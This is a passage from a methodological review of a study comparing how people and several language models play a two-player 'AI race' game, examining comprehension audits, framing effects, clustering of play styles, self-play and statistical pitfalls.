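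The exclusions are also hard to follow. Fernández Domingos and Han say they started with the 340 people who finished, removed two with no recorded nationality and added one whose race broke off after four rounds. That makes 339, but their regression includes 338. Pham and colleagues use 340 people to compare full sequences and 341 for some other measures. A single record will hardly change an average, but anyone using the data should list which participants each result includes.

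Finally, the sample has to suit the question. These data show how one group of online volunteers, with an average age of 28.5, played a short game for a prize of £2. The volunteers were not AI developers, and the experiment did not test whether people who run AI companies would make the same choices.

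## Testing whether a model follows the game

The volunteers had to pass a comprehension test before they could race. A language model doesn't have to unless the researcher adds a test, because the program accepts any reply it can read as Safe or Unsafe. Pham and colleagues gave such a test to only one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, asking it 41 questions about the game. It recalled the rules almost perfectly but usually got the state of the race wrong. However, it is a small model and isn't one of the seven whose play they compare with people.

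### Why a valid move proves little

A model's mistakes are harder to spot in a repeated game than in arithmetic. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) point out in *Nicer Than Humans* that any sequence of moves in a Prisoner's Dilemma could be plausible, so the moves alone cannot show whether a model understood the rules. The model's own explanation isn't reliable evidence either, because the model gives it after choosing and can make it up.

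Filtering the replies doesn't show that a model follows the game either. The filter in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* accepts either of two letters, so a program that chose between them at random would pass.

In the race, a single misreading can decide who gets the prize. Suppose a model plays A in the earlier five-round example and fails to detect after round three that it is half a step behind. If it keeps playing Safe, it finishes with 4.6. Playing Unsafe in round four would have led to a tie and raised its expected earnings to 49.3.

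The program in these races gives the model the current state before every decision, so a misreading may last only one round. But the move it leads to has lasting effects, because it changes the players' progress, payoffs and risk, and the opponent sees it before choosing again.

A model that keeps its own running total can also compound its mistakes, because each wrong total becomes the starting point for the next. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the simplest version of the mathematics. A model that makes each update correctly with probability p and never corrects a mistake completes t updates without error with probability p^t. If it had a 95% chance of getting each update right, it would get through nine rounds without a mistake 63% of the time. With a 99% chance, it would do so 91% of the time.

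Models that answer without reasoning first can do worse than this formula suggests. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running sum. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but the chance that it had made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the history, later accuracy dropped further, as if the models were imitating their own errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem.

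### Checking the program, then the model

The scoring program needs checking first, because a mistake there would affect every race no matter how well the model understood the game. One way to check it is to run races with known results, such as the five-round example. The test should also include a tie, since the human study's supplement gives two versions of what a tied player can lose.

The questions then move from recalling the rules to using them. The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did on each kind. The example questions are based on the five-round race and are not the researchers' wording.

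| What the model must do | Example | Correct answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a rule | How much progress does Unsafe add? | 1.5 | 97.4% |
| Look up a one-round payoff | You play Safe and your opponent plays Unsafe. What do you earn? | 0.6 | 100.0% |
| Reconstruct the state | Given the moves in rounds one to three, how far has B got? | 3.5 | 37.0% |
| Update the state | B has 3.5 and plays Safe. How far has B got now? | 4.5 | 22.2% |
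| Score the end of a race | B wins with stage payoffs of 6.4 and has no setback. What does B earn? | 106.4 | 53.3% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | B has 106.4 at stake and a 12% setback probability. What does B earn on average? | About 93.6 | 16.7% |

Pham and colleagues asked each question in several forms and kept all 685 answers, of which 59.1% were correct. The model did well on questions that the rules answered directly, but badly on those that required combining the rules with what had happened in the race. A test that covered only the rules would therefore have overstated how well the model understood the game.

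The exact percentages deserve less weight than this pattern. The audit's 41 questions are split across six categories, an average of fewer than seven each, and repeated answers to the same question are not independent evidence. The volunteers did not take this audit, so there is no human score for comparison, and many people might also struggle to calculate an expected payoff.

The format of a reply was a poor guide to whether the model understood the game. Only 32.1% of the replies followed the requested one-line format, but the researchers' program could extract an answer from every one. The researchers therefore scored format and correctness separately, so that a correct answer in the wrong format would not count as a misunderstanding.

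Some of the mistakes were arithmetic. When the prompt included a verified calculator result, accuracy rose from 52.1% to 75.6%. Almost a quarter of the answers were still wrong, so poor arithmetic cannot explain all the mistakes.

The last check was whether the model's answers stayed the same when the questions were reworded. Reversing the order of the answer options did not change the answer in any of seven pairs. Paraphrasing changed the answer in 12 of 41 pairs, but only three of these changes made a right answer wrong or a wrong one right. All three were on questions about the state or end of the race, including the player's own accumulated risk. In the other nine pairs, the answer changed but the score did not, so accuracy can look more stable than the answers are.

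### Giving the model the arithmetic

A model that fails these questions might still play sensibly, so Pham and colleagues also checked whether help with the arithmetic changed its moves. They added a card to the prompt with four rows, one for each combination of the two players' actions. Each row gave the player's immediate payoff, its progress and the effect on its setback risk. The card contained only what a player could work out from the rules, and did not reveal the opponent's move or when the race would end.

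| | Without the card | With the card |
|---|---|---|
| Races | 30 | 30 |
| Decisions | 558 | 558 |
| Unsafe rate | 52.0% | 60.8% |
| 95% confidence interval | 48.0–55.9% | 51.2–67.9% |
| Average earnings | 42.77 | 42.21 |

The Unsafe rate rose by almost nine percentage points, but the intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence that the card changed behaviour. Overlap doesn't rule out a real effect, especially as the researchers matched the races by risk cap and length. An interval for the difference would be more informative. Only 3.3% of first-round choices changed, and most of the divergence came later, after earlier moves had altered the state of the game.

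The card also didn't make the model a better player, since average earnings barely changed. It may even have pushed the model towards Unsafe. Every comparison on the card shows Unsafe earning 1.4 more in the current round, but the card doesn't give the value of a half-step lead or the effect of a setback on total earnings. The description of this test doesn't name the model that played, so readers can't link the result to the audit scores.

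### Changing the story and the letters

Pham and colleagues next kept the rules but presented the game through eight cover stories and replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct played 768 races at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model give its most likely reply each time. In the technology story, it never played Unsafe at any risk cap. In the other stories, its Unsafe rate ranged from 0% to about 33%.

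The effect of the stories depended on which letter stood for Safe, so this range does not measure the stories' effect alone. Six comparisons with an abstract version of the game showed a difference when P stood for Safe, the largest being 34.0 percentage points, but every comparison showed no difference at all when Q did.

One possible explanation is that the model favoured both the Safe action and the letter Q, although a player who understood the game would have no reason to prefer either letter. If Q meant Safe, both preferences would lead to the same choice, and the story would make no difference. If P meant Safe, the preferences would conflict, and the story could affect the choice.

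The experiment cannot confirm this, because Pham and colleagues alternated the coding between odd- and even-numbered repetitions instead of running each repetition under both codings. Repetitions can also differ in other ways, such as when chance ends the race. A difference between the codings could therefore come from the letters or from the particular races in which the model saw them.

The matched races all began with the same move, whatever the story, and diverged only later. To measure the effect of the wording alone, the researchers asked for one new move in each of 1,536 combinations of saved position and presentation, without carrying that move forward into the race. The largest gap was 16.7 points. This suggests that feedback during a race can widen a small initial difference, although the researchers warn against comparing the two figures directly.

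The model also failed the accompanying comprehension check, updating the state correctly only 12.5% of the time and scoring the end of the race correctly only 17.2% of the time. The test therefore shows that this model's output depended on the presentation, but it doesn't show how a player who understood the game would respond to a new story.

### Framing in other games

Larger models also respond to stories and labels. In *Framing the Game* (2025), Robinson and Burden had a language model write short stories that all described a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The stories varied in topic, in whether the world was real or imaginary, and in whether the players were allies, enemies or neutral. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B then each chose between two options.

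GPT-4o cooperated with allies 72% of the time and with enemies 44%. Llama cooperated in 75% of stories about global politics in the 21st century but in only 26% of stories about sport. Less predictably, GPT-4o cooperated with allies in 98% of stories set in the real fifth century, but in only 37% when the world was imaginary. The models' choices varied just as much when they identified the game as a Prisoner's Dilemma.

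These stories did not state the payoffs as numbers, so some of the variation may come from what each story implied about the stakes. The AI race game does give numbers, which could leave less room for interpretation.

That explanation doesn't account for the effect of the labels. Robinson and Burden showed the models each story twice, swapping options A and B the second time. The decision changed in 15% of cases for Claude and Llama and 21% for GPT-4o. Some of these changes could be random, but the models usually cooperated less when cooperation was the second option, which suggests that the order had a real effect.

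People respond to framing too. Robinson and Burden cite several experiments in which people played a Prisoner's Dilemma differently depending on how it was described. So a model that plays differently in a new story may still understand the game, and may even be behaving as people do. The volunteers in the AI race all saw the same description, so their data cannot show how much a different one would have changed their Unsafe rate.

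Some researchers try to avoid the problem by removing the story. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* describes only the payoffs, and the Prisoner's Dilemma study with the letter filter never mentions the game's name or a prison. This removes obvious cues, but the P and Q test suggests that even a bare letter may not be neutral. A comparison with the volunteers still has to start from the wording they were given, but testing other wordings can show how much the result depends on it.

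### The seven models without an audit

The main comparison with people covers GPT-5-nano, GPT-5.4-nano, three Gemini Flash models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. None of these models took the 41-question audit, although Pham and colleagues argue that researchers should check understanding before interpreting behaviour. Neither Qwen's near-perfect rule recall nor its errors show whether these other models understood the race.

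Tests suggest that other models, like Qwen, know a game's rules better than they track its state. The closest match is *Indirect tipping* (2026), which tested four models on the rules and history of a repeated game. Phi, Qwen and DeepSeek answered at least 99% of the rule questions correctly, as did Llama except on payoffs, where it scored 82%. When asked how many times a player had chosen a given action, Phi scored 97%, DeepSeek 93%, Qwen 76% and Llama 68%. A player in the AI race needs this count to work out its setback probability.

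*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) tested state tracking in 35 games written in a formal language. The models had to give the complete state after one step, or after five steps from the start. In another version of the five-step test, the researchers replaced the meaningful names in the rules with random strings or unrelated dictionary words. The table gives the share of states that were exactly right.

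| Model | One step | Five steps | Five steps, random strings | Five steps, unrelated words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.6% | 73.4% | 64.3% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.6% | 59.1% | 41.1% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 80.6% | 38.9% | 7.9% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.3% | 13.3% | 5.9% | 0.1% |

These games include chess and checkers, whose states are much more complicated than two companies' progress and earnings, so the scores don't predict how well a model would follow the AI race game. But they show that changing names can make a game harder to follow even when its logic stays the same. A P and Q test may therefore make the race harder for the model to understand, as well as reveal a preference for one letter.

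Świechowski and colleagues also found that the Gemini models sometimes added rules that seemed sensible but weren't in the game. In one trading game, they added a rule that buying one kind of goods meant losing another. A model could easily make a similar mistake in the AI race by adding a risk of setback for a player who finishes behind after playing Unsafe. Under the actual rules, that player never faces a setback, however often it played Unsafe. An audit should test this case directly.

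More recent models can also fail to update a state correctly. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven large models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with their reasoning modes switched off. Each model received the current state of a simulated system and the code for an action, and had to predict the new state. All seven were right at least 97% of the time when the action changed nothing, but much less often when it changed something. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, was right in 22% of cases with one or two changes and 8.5% of cases with three to six.

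The scoring counted a whole state as wrong if any value in it was wrong, and some updates depended on information the model might not have been able to infer, such as clock readings. The systems were also more complex than the race, where most updates are simple additions. These results show that a new and capable model can still make bookkeeping errors, but not that it would make them in the race.

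Models can keep track of much longer tasks when they reason before answering. Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in one reply while staying at least 80% accurate. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without reasoning, even very large models reached no more than six. An average race lasts nine rounds, so a strong reasoning model should be able to keep track of it. Reports of race results should therefore state whether the model could reason before each move.

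This is less reassuring for the smaller models in the comparison. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, solved 44.1% of the interactive reasoning games in *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), while the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 74.2%. These games test more than keeping track of a game, so the lower score doesn't show that Flash-Lite would misunderstand the race, but it is a reason not to assume that all seven models follow the race equally well.

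### Making the game easier to follow

The simplest remedy is to put running totals in the prompt. Fontana and colleagues found that Llama 2 was poor at counting actions and adding up points from a list of past rounds, but nearly perfect when the prompt included the totals. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) used the same kind of questions in a different game, and accuracy was nearly always above 80%.

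Newer models may gain less from such help. *TurnFlow* (2026) tested three aids in longer conversations with users and reports gains of 3.6% for Qwen3.6-Plus from reminders to track the state, 7.3% for an OpenAI model from summaries of the state, and 4.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro from a chance to correct its reply. It also found that models given all the information at once could solve many of the tasks they had failed in conversation, so the difficulty often came from the conversation itself.

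Running totals also suit the comparison with people, because the volunteers saw them too. A card with calculated consequences gives the model more help than running totals do and may change how it plays. Whatever help the researcher chooses, the audit and the races should use the same prompt, and every model compared should take the audit.

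## Running two-player races and comparing the spread of play

Pham and colleagues compared the first five rounds of 340 people's races with 60 trajectories (sequences of actions and positions) from each of seven language models. Six of the models showed less variety in their play than people did. The seventh, GPT-5.4-nano, was about as varied as the human sample on one measure, and so were the seven models pooled together. None of the seven took the comprehension audit, so these results describe only how they played.

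### Setting up the comparison

Each model played 30 races against itself, and each race produced two trajectories, one from each seat, for a total of 60. The five OpenAI and Google models played ten races at each risk cap, with nothing in the prompt about the executive's character or attitude to risk. The two Claude models played their races separately from this batch of 150.

Pham and colleagues used only the first five rounds of each race. Every race lasts at least that long, so all the trajectories are the same length. They described each round with three numbers: the player's action, the opponent's action and the player's lead or deficit when the round began. That gives 15 numbers per trajectory, one of which is always zero because both players start level.

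The variety in a model's races also depends on its temperature, because higher settings make replies more random. If a model at temperature zero always gave the same reply to the same prompt, and both players received the same information, the two copies would choose the same action in every round. Every race at a given cap would then have the same first five rounds, so the model could produce only three different trajectories, one for each cap, however many races it played.

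Replies can vary even at temperature zero. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, attributes this to rounding in the computation, changes in the provider's systems and unannounced updates to the model. Researchers also can't always choose the temperature. GPT-5-mini, from the same family as GPT-5-nano, has a fixed temperature of 1, according to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026).

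Pham and colleagues also note that the models ran through different providers and under protocols that were not identical. Some of the difference in spread between two models could come from the set-up rather than the models.

### Why a matching average proves little

Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano chose it least often, at 17%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5 at 22%, Claude Opus 5 at 33% and GPT-5.4-nano at 54%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% for Gemini 3 Flash to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

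These averages combine three risk caps, so they can hide opposite kinds of play. Opus 5 averaged 33% Unsafe, but few of its races were close to that figure. It played Unsafe almost every time at the 10% cap and almost never at the 90% cap.

The similar gap between winners and losers in how often they chose Unsafe is also no evidence that models play like people, because the rules produce such a gap. Both players complete the same number of rounds, so whoever has chosen Unsafe more often is always ahead. Human winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than human losers, and across the models the gap was about 20 points. Two players who tossed a coin in each of nine rounds would differ by about 23 points on average, leaving out ties.

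### Grouping similar races

Pham and colleagues compared whole trajectories using a clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN. It treats each trajectory as a point positioned according to its 15 numbers, so similar races lie close together. It groups points that are crowded together and leaves out isolated ones. The researchers required at least 15 trajectories per group but did not specify in advance which strategies the groups should represent.

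Of the 760 trajectories, 662 fell into eleven groups, or archetypes, and the other 98 (12.9%) were left out. In the largest archetype, with 138 trajectories, both players opened with Safe. In the next largest, with 124, both players chose Unsafe in round two.

All eleven archetypes occur among people, while most of the models used only a few:

- **GPT-5-nano** had 95% of its trajectories in three archetypes, all mostly Safe.
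- **Claude Opus 5** had 100% in two archetypes.
- **Claude Sonnet 5** had 93% in the same two archetypes.
- **GPT-5.4-nano** had 52% in no archetype at all, the highest share of any population.

Pham and colleagues describe both of Opus 5's archetypes as opening with a round in which both players chose Safe, which is hard to reconcile with the model's other results. If it played Unsafe throughout its races at the 10% cap and Safe throughout the rest, it would average exactly one-third Unsafe, which matches the reported 33%. If the races at the 10% cap had opened with Safe, they would have contributed less than 27 points to that average, and the remainder would have to come from Unsafe choices at the higher caps. The description of the archetypes is worth checking against the individual races before anyone relies on it.

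Falling outside every archetype does not make a model's play sophisticated, because a program that chose at random would probably also fall outside them much of the time. There is one way to play Safe for all five rounds, but there are ten ways to play Unsafe in exactly two of them. Counting the opponent's moves as well, there are 1,024 possible sequences of play over five rounds. Pham and colleagues found dense groups at the mostly Safe and mostly Unsafe ends, with mixed trajectories scattered in between.

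About 54 people, or 16% of the human sample, also fit none of the archetypes, judging by a later test that included the 286 who did. In that test, people's choices in the gambling task differed between archetypes, even though those choices did not predict how often people played Unsafe overall. This suggests that the archetypes capture some real differences between people, but the evidence comes from a single exploratory test.

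The algorithm also gives early moves more weight than late ones. A different first move changes the gap between the players at the start of each of the next four rounds, but the last gap is recorded before the fifth move. Two players who behave differently only at the end may therefore share an archetype.

### Four patterns in the human data

Pham and colleagues also grouped the human data alone, then checked where the models fitted. They described each of 341 participants with five measures: overall Unsafe rate, response to the opponent's last action, response to being ahead or behind, tendency to repeat the last action, and first move. The k-means algorithm then divided the participants into four groups, placing each person in the group with the nearest centre.

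The researchers named the groups after their main features. Cautious starters tend to open with Safe, while aggressive starters tend to open with Unsafe and respond in kind to their opponent. Catch-up players react to falling behind, and persisters tend to repeat their last choice. The researchers then assigned each model trajectory to the nearest human group.

The table shows the results, including those for two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, that were not part of the main comparison. The last column, calculated from the published shares, gives the chance that two trajectories picked at random from the same population belong to the same group, so a lower figure means more variety.

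| Population | Cautious starter | Aggressive starter | Catch-up | Persister | Chance that two match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 39.0% | 49.9% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 41% |
| GPT-5-nano | 99.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 51.7% | 33.3% | 3.3% | 11.7% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.7% | 78.3% | 20.0% | 0% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0% | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0% | 76.7% | 23.3% | 0% | 64% |
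| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77.5% | 20.8% | 1.7% | 0% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.3% | 72.5% | 24.2% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 14.2% | 59.2% | 26.7% | 0% | 44% |

People look less varied here than in the first analysis, since 89% of them belong to two groups. Six of the seven main models are still clearly more concentrated than people. The exception is GPT-5.4-nano, whose two-point difference from people is too small to be meaningful. GPT-5.6 Terra also comes close to the human figure, but it has far fewer cautious starters.

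Pham and colleagues call their division into groups noisy and exploratory. Its silhouette score, which measures how well the groups are separated and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.24 to 0.32, whether they used three, four or five groups.

The method also has no category for play unlike that of any human group, so it assigns every GPT-5.4-nano trajectory to a human group, although HDBSCAN left out more than half of them. Some measures don't work for a model that never changes its action. If it plays Safe throughout, its play doesn't show whether it would respond to being behind, so its place in the table depends partly on how the researchers handle the missing variation.

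### Narrow play and extreme play

A model's play is narrow if its races resemble one another, and extreme if its Unsafe rate is close to 0% or 100%. The two often go together, because a player who almost always chooses the same action has few ways to vary. A researcher who uses extreme play to stand in for people will get the wrong average. Narrow play can match people's average and still leave out most of the ways they behave.

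GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite vary less in their play than people do. Of the seven models, GPT-5-nano comes closest to always playing Safe, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite comes closest to always playing Unsafe. Sonnet 5 and the other two Gemini models also vary less than people and lean toward either Safe or Unsafe, but less strongly.

Opus 5 has only two main ways of playing, and they are close to opposite extremes. Its average of 33% therefore looks moderate even though most of its races are not. GPT-5.4-nano averages near 50%, and its trajectories vary widely.

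*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) similarly distinguishes how often a model sticks to one action from which action it sticks to. In that study, Claude mixed its choices, while Qwen and Grok switched between constant cooperation and constant defection. Claude Opus 5's play in the race was all-or-nothing, which suggests that a model family's behaviour in one game is a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

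### Guessing who played

Pham and colleagues tested whether each population had its own style by trying to identify who had played from five rounds of play. They used a small decision tree, a program that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, and repeatedly trained it on four-fifths of the data and tested it on the rest. Its predictions were correct 38.9% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing among the eight populations (people and the seven models).

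This comparison may make the tree look better than it is. People account for 340 of the 760 trajectories, so a program that always answered "human" would be right 45% of the time if every trajectory counted equally. The results for individual populations are more useful. The tree correctly classified 96.7% of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's trajectories and 63.3% of GPT-5-nano's. It misclassified another 31.7% of GPT-5-nano's as Opus 5's, because both models' races often begin with mutual Safe play.

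The tree recognised only 33.2% of human trajectories as human, the lowest figure Pham and colleagues report for any population. This is slightly inconsistent with the reported overall accuracy of 38.9%, which would have to be about 41% or more if 33.2% were the lowest figure. The figures for individual populations may come from a different run of the tree, so small differences between them should not carry much weight.

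Pham and colleagues attribute the low human figure to the diversity of human play. This is plausible, but a small decision tree would have trouble recognising any population whose play varies widely, including one that played at random. The result shows more clearly that many human trajectories resemble those of one model or another. People differ from each model partly because some play like GPT-5-nano and others like Gemini.

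### Would 60 people look as varied?

A sample of 340 people will contain more rare patterns than a sample of 60 runs, even if both come from equally varied populations. If 2% of players follow some pattern, a sample of 60 has a 30% chance of missing it, compared with 0.1% for a sample of 340. An archetype also counts as present among people if only one person fits it, so finding all eleven in the human sample is weaker evidence of varied play than it seems.

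The minimum group size of 15 trajectories also favors people, because 15 is about 4% of the human sample but a quarter of any one model's. A fairly uncommon human pattern can form an archetype by itself, while a model's pattern would have to be much more common or resemble the play of others.

But sample size cannot explain why some models' play is so concentrated. Among people, 39% are cautious starters, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite produced no trajectories of this type. If its trajectories came from the same mixture as people's, the chance of seeing no cautious starters would be less than one in a million, even counting only one trajectory from each of its 30 races.

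A fair test would repeatedly draw 30 pairs of people, ten at each cap, and count how many archetypes appear each time. Drawing equally from each cap would also correct for an imbalance in the human sample, which has more people at the 90% cap than at the others, while the OpenAI and Google models played equally often at each. The pairs should stay together because opponents influence each other. The public data are detailed enough to run this test without new participants.

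### When every opponent is a copy

Playing only against copies affects the comparison with people because the 15 numbers include the opponent's five actions and the gaps between the players. A person who played Safe in all five rounds could have faced any of 32 sequences of opposing moves, and could have ended up in different archetypes depending on the sequence, but a model that always plays Safe meets only Safe in self-play and produces the same trajectory every time. Some of the variety attributed to people therefore comes from differences between their opponents' moves.

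Self-play can also hide a model's ability to respond to its opponent. A Conditionally Safe player looks like an Always Safe one in self-play, but it will produce many different sequences of moves against a varied group of opponents. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from the Prisoner's Dilemma. The larger models cooperated every time with copies of themselves, but when they played a smaller model that usually defected, both sides ended up defecting.

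*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports similar results. In one part of the study, most of the 16 models cooperated about as much in self-play as with other models, or more. Self-play can therefore give a misleading average as well as a misleading spread.

Models do not always adapt their play to different opponents. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in a game where six players contribute to a shared fund over ten rounds and may lose their savings if the group misses a target. In self-play, four models contributed roughly an equal share whenever there was any risk. The researchers then placed each model with five scripted partners who contributed nothing, which put the target out of reach. The best response was to contribute nothing too, but no model consistently did so.

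That study shares several authors with the AI race paper, including Phu-Hoa Pham and The Anh Han, and it addresses the self-play problem more fully. Besides using scripted partners, it includes 1,500 games that mix two models in the same group. Huynh and colleagues also treat each game, rather than each player, as the unit of analysis because players in the same game share a history.

A similar design would work for the race. Researchers could pair different models, or have each model play against the four simple strategies from the evolutionary model. Comparing only each model's own five actions would then show how much its play varies. If the clustering still included the opponents' moves, a model that always plays Safe would look varied because its opponents played differently from one another.

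### One player or many

Sixty runs of one model are more like one person playing 60 times than 60 people playing once. Lin warns that treating repeated responses from one model as independent participants is pseudoreplication, which means counting related observations as if each were new evidence. This mistake can make chance differences look statistically significant, especially if the model's responses vary little.

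Repeated runs are the right data for describing one model under fixed conditions. *Answering the persona, not the person*, for example, gave GPT-5-mini the same information in three separate calls to see how much its answers changed. A claim about language models in general requires a sample of models. Pham and colleagues used seven, several from the same company, so their 420 trajectories are not 420 independent pieces of evidence about models. Lin recommends treating comparisons between so few models as descriptions of those models only.

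Each person played only one race, so the human data don't show how much one person's play would vary over 60 races. Some of the spread between people must be chance. If every participant had the same 56% chance of choosing Unsafe in each round, about 2% would still play Safe in all five rounds and about 6% would play Unsafe in all five. Individual Unsafe rates would have a standard deviation of 22 percentage points.

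A wide range of human Unsafe rates does not by itself prove that people use different strategies. To separate stable differences from chance, researchers would need the same people to play many races. If individuals were as consistent as GPT-5-nano, most of the human variation would come from differences between people. If one person varied as much as the whole sample, the models would be unusually consistent even compared with an individual.

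The choice of models also limits the claim. Most of the seven models are small and inexpensive, such as the two nano models and the two Flash-Lite models. Opus 5 is much larger and still used only two archetypes, but one model is not enough to show how size affects play.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested models from one family, Qwen 2.5, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), in a game about contributing to a shared fund. First-round contributions became more spread out as either model size or temperature increased.

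However, more spread did not make the models play like people. Human contributions fell over the rounds, while the models' contributions stayed level or rose. Teo concludes that changing the settings can recover some of the variety in human choices but not the reasoning behind it. The study is a working draft about older models, so its estimates may not apply to the seven models in the race. But it shows why raising the temperature until the spread looks human would not make models play as people do.

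### What happens when the models are pooled

A pool of different models is a fairer counterpart to a group of different people than a single model is, because play probably varies more between models than within one. In a game where players take turns deciding whether to stop, *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) found that behaviour depended more on which model was playing than on the version of the game or the prompt.

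The published race results allow a rough check. The table below averages the seven models' shares of the four human-derived groups, weighting each model equally.

| Population | Cautious starter | Aggressive starter | Catch-up | Persister | Chance that two match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 39% | 50% | 6% | 6% | 41% |
| Seven models pooled | 42% | 47% | 9% | 2% | 41% |
| The same pool without Gemini | 74% | 22% | 1% | 3% | 60% |

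The full pool's spread of play is very close to the human sample's, and its average Unsafe rate over five rounds is also similar, at about 51%. On this measure, people are more diverse than most individual models but not more diverse than all seven combined. The evidence therefore supports the title's claim better when one model is used at a time than as a general difference between people and language models.

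The resemblance to human play depends on which models are in the pool. In the last row, which leaves out the three Gemini models, almost three-quarters of the trajectories belong to cautious starters, and much of the resemblance disappears. Nobody chose the seven models to represent the variety of human players, so the close match may be a coincidence. Opposite tendencies can also cancel out in an average, a problem that *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* found when pooling models across languages.

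Pham and colleagues did not draw smaller human samples, pair different models in the two-player races, or compare a pool of different models with people. Drawing smaller human samples would be easiest and would show how much the number of archetypes depends on sample size. Mixed pairings would show how much of the models' narrow range of play comes from playing against copies of themselves. A pool could show whether a group of models covers the range of human play, but only if researchers chose its members and their weights before looking at the human results. Otherwise, they could keep adding and removing models until the pool matched those results.

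## Finding out what the choices respond to

Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose Unsafe at similar rates over whole races, 75% and 72% of the time, but Gemini 3 Flash's choices varied more with the risk cap. Its Unsafe rate fell by 46 percentage points between the 10% and 90% caps, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's fell by 21.

Two players can have the same Unsafe rate but respond differently to their opponents. A player who chooses by coin toss each round plays Unsafe 50% of the time on average, and so does one who copies an opponent who plays Unsafe half the time. If the opponent started playing Unsafe less often, only the copier's rate would fall.

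Pham and colleagues look for the rule behind the choices in two ways. They compare Unsafe rates at different risk caps, which is an experiment because the researchers set the cap. They also check which facts known before a choice help predict it, but this finds only associations, because most of those facts result from earlier moves.

### Changing the risk cap

The table gives Unsafe rates for the five OpenAI and Google models. The last column is the change from the lowest cap to the highest, in percentage points.

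| Model | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% | +2.2 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% | −1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% | −46.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% | −30.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% | −21.2 |

Each rate comes from only ten races, so small differences are weak evidence. Even if every decision were independent, chance could easily produce the eight-point dip in GPT-5.4-nano's rate at the 60% cap. Neither OpenAI model shows a clear response to the cap, although Pham and colleagues describe the Gemini models as moving in the opposite direction from both of them.

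None of the five language models matches the evolutionary model's predicted rates of 99.2%, 98.0% and 1.9%. The Gemini models' rates start high and fall, as predicted, but the fall is gradual, and they are still between 54% and 70% at the highest cap. GPT-5-nano comes fairly close to the prediction at 90%, but only because it plays mostly Safe at every cap.

People didn't show the predicted collapse either. Their Unsafe rate was about eight points lower at the two higher caps than at the lowest, so the Gemini models responded to the cap more strongly than people did.

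Pham and colleagues fitted three logistic regressions to the races of these five models to test whether the models respond differently to the cap. One included only the cap, another only the model's identity, and the third gave each model its own response to the cap. The third fitted far better than the one with identity alone (χ² = 354.7 with 10 degrees of freedom, p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁷⁰).

The statistic's exact value is treated as approximate because two of the Gemini models chose Unsafe every time at the 10% cap, and logistic regression cannot produce a finite estimate for a rate of 100%. Tests of this kind also usually assume that decisions are independent, but decisions in the same race affect one another.

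Another problem with using this test to show that the curves differ in shape is that the regression with identity alone leaves out the cap. The third regression would therefore fit better even if the cap lowered every model's rate in the same way. A stricter test would compare it with a regression that includes both the cap and the model's identity but gives all five models the same response to the cap. The curves probably do differ in shape, since a shared response is hard to reconcile with a 46-point fall for Gemini 3 Flash and no fall for GPT-5-nano.

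### Predicting the next choice

For the second method, Pham and colleagues trained a separate random forest on each population's decisions from round two on. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a slightly different sample of the data. The forests used five inputs: the player's own last action, the opponent's last action, the player's lead or deficit, the risk cap and the round number.

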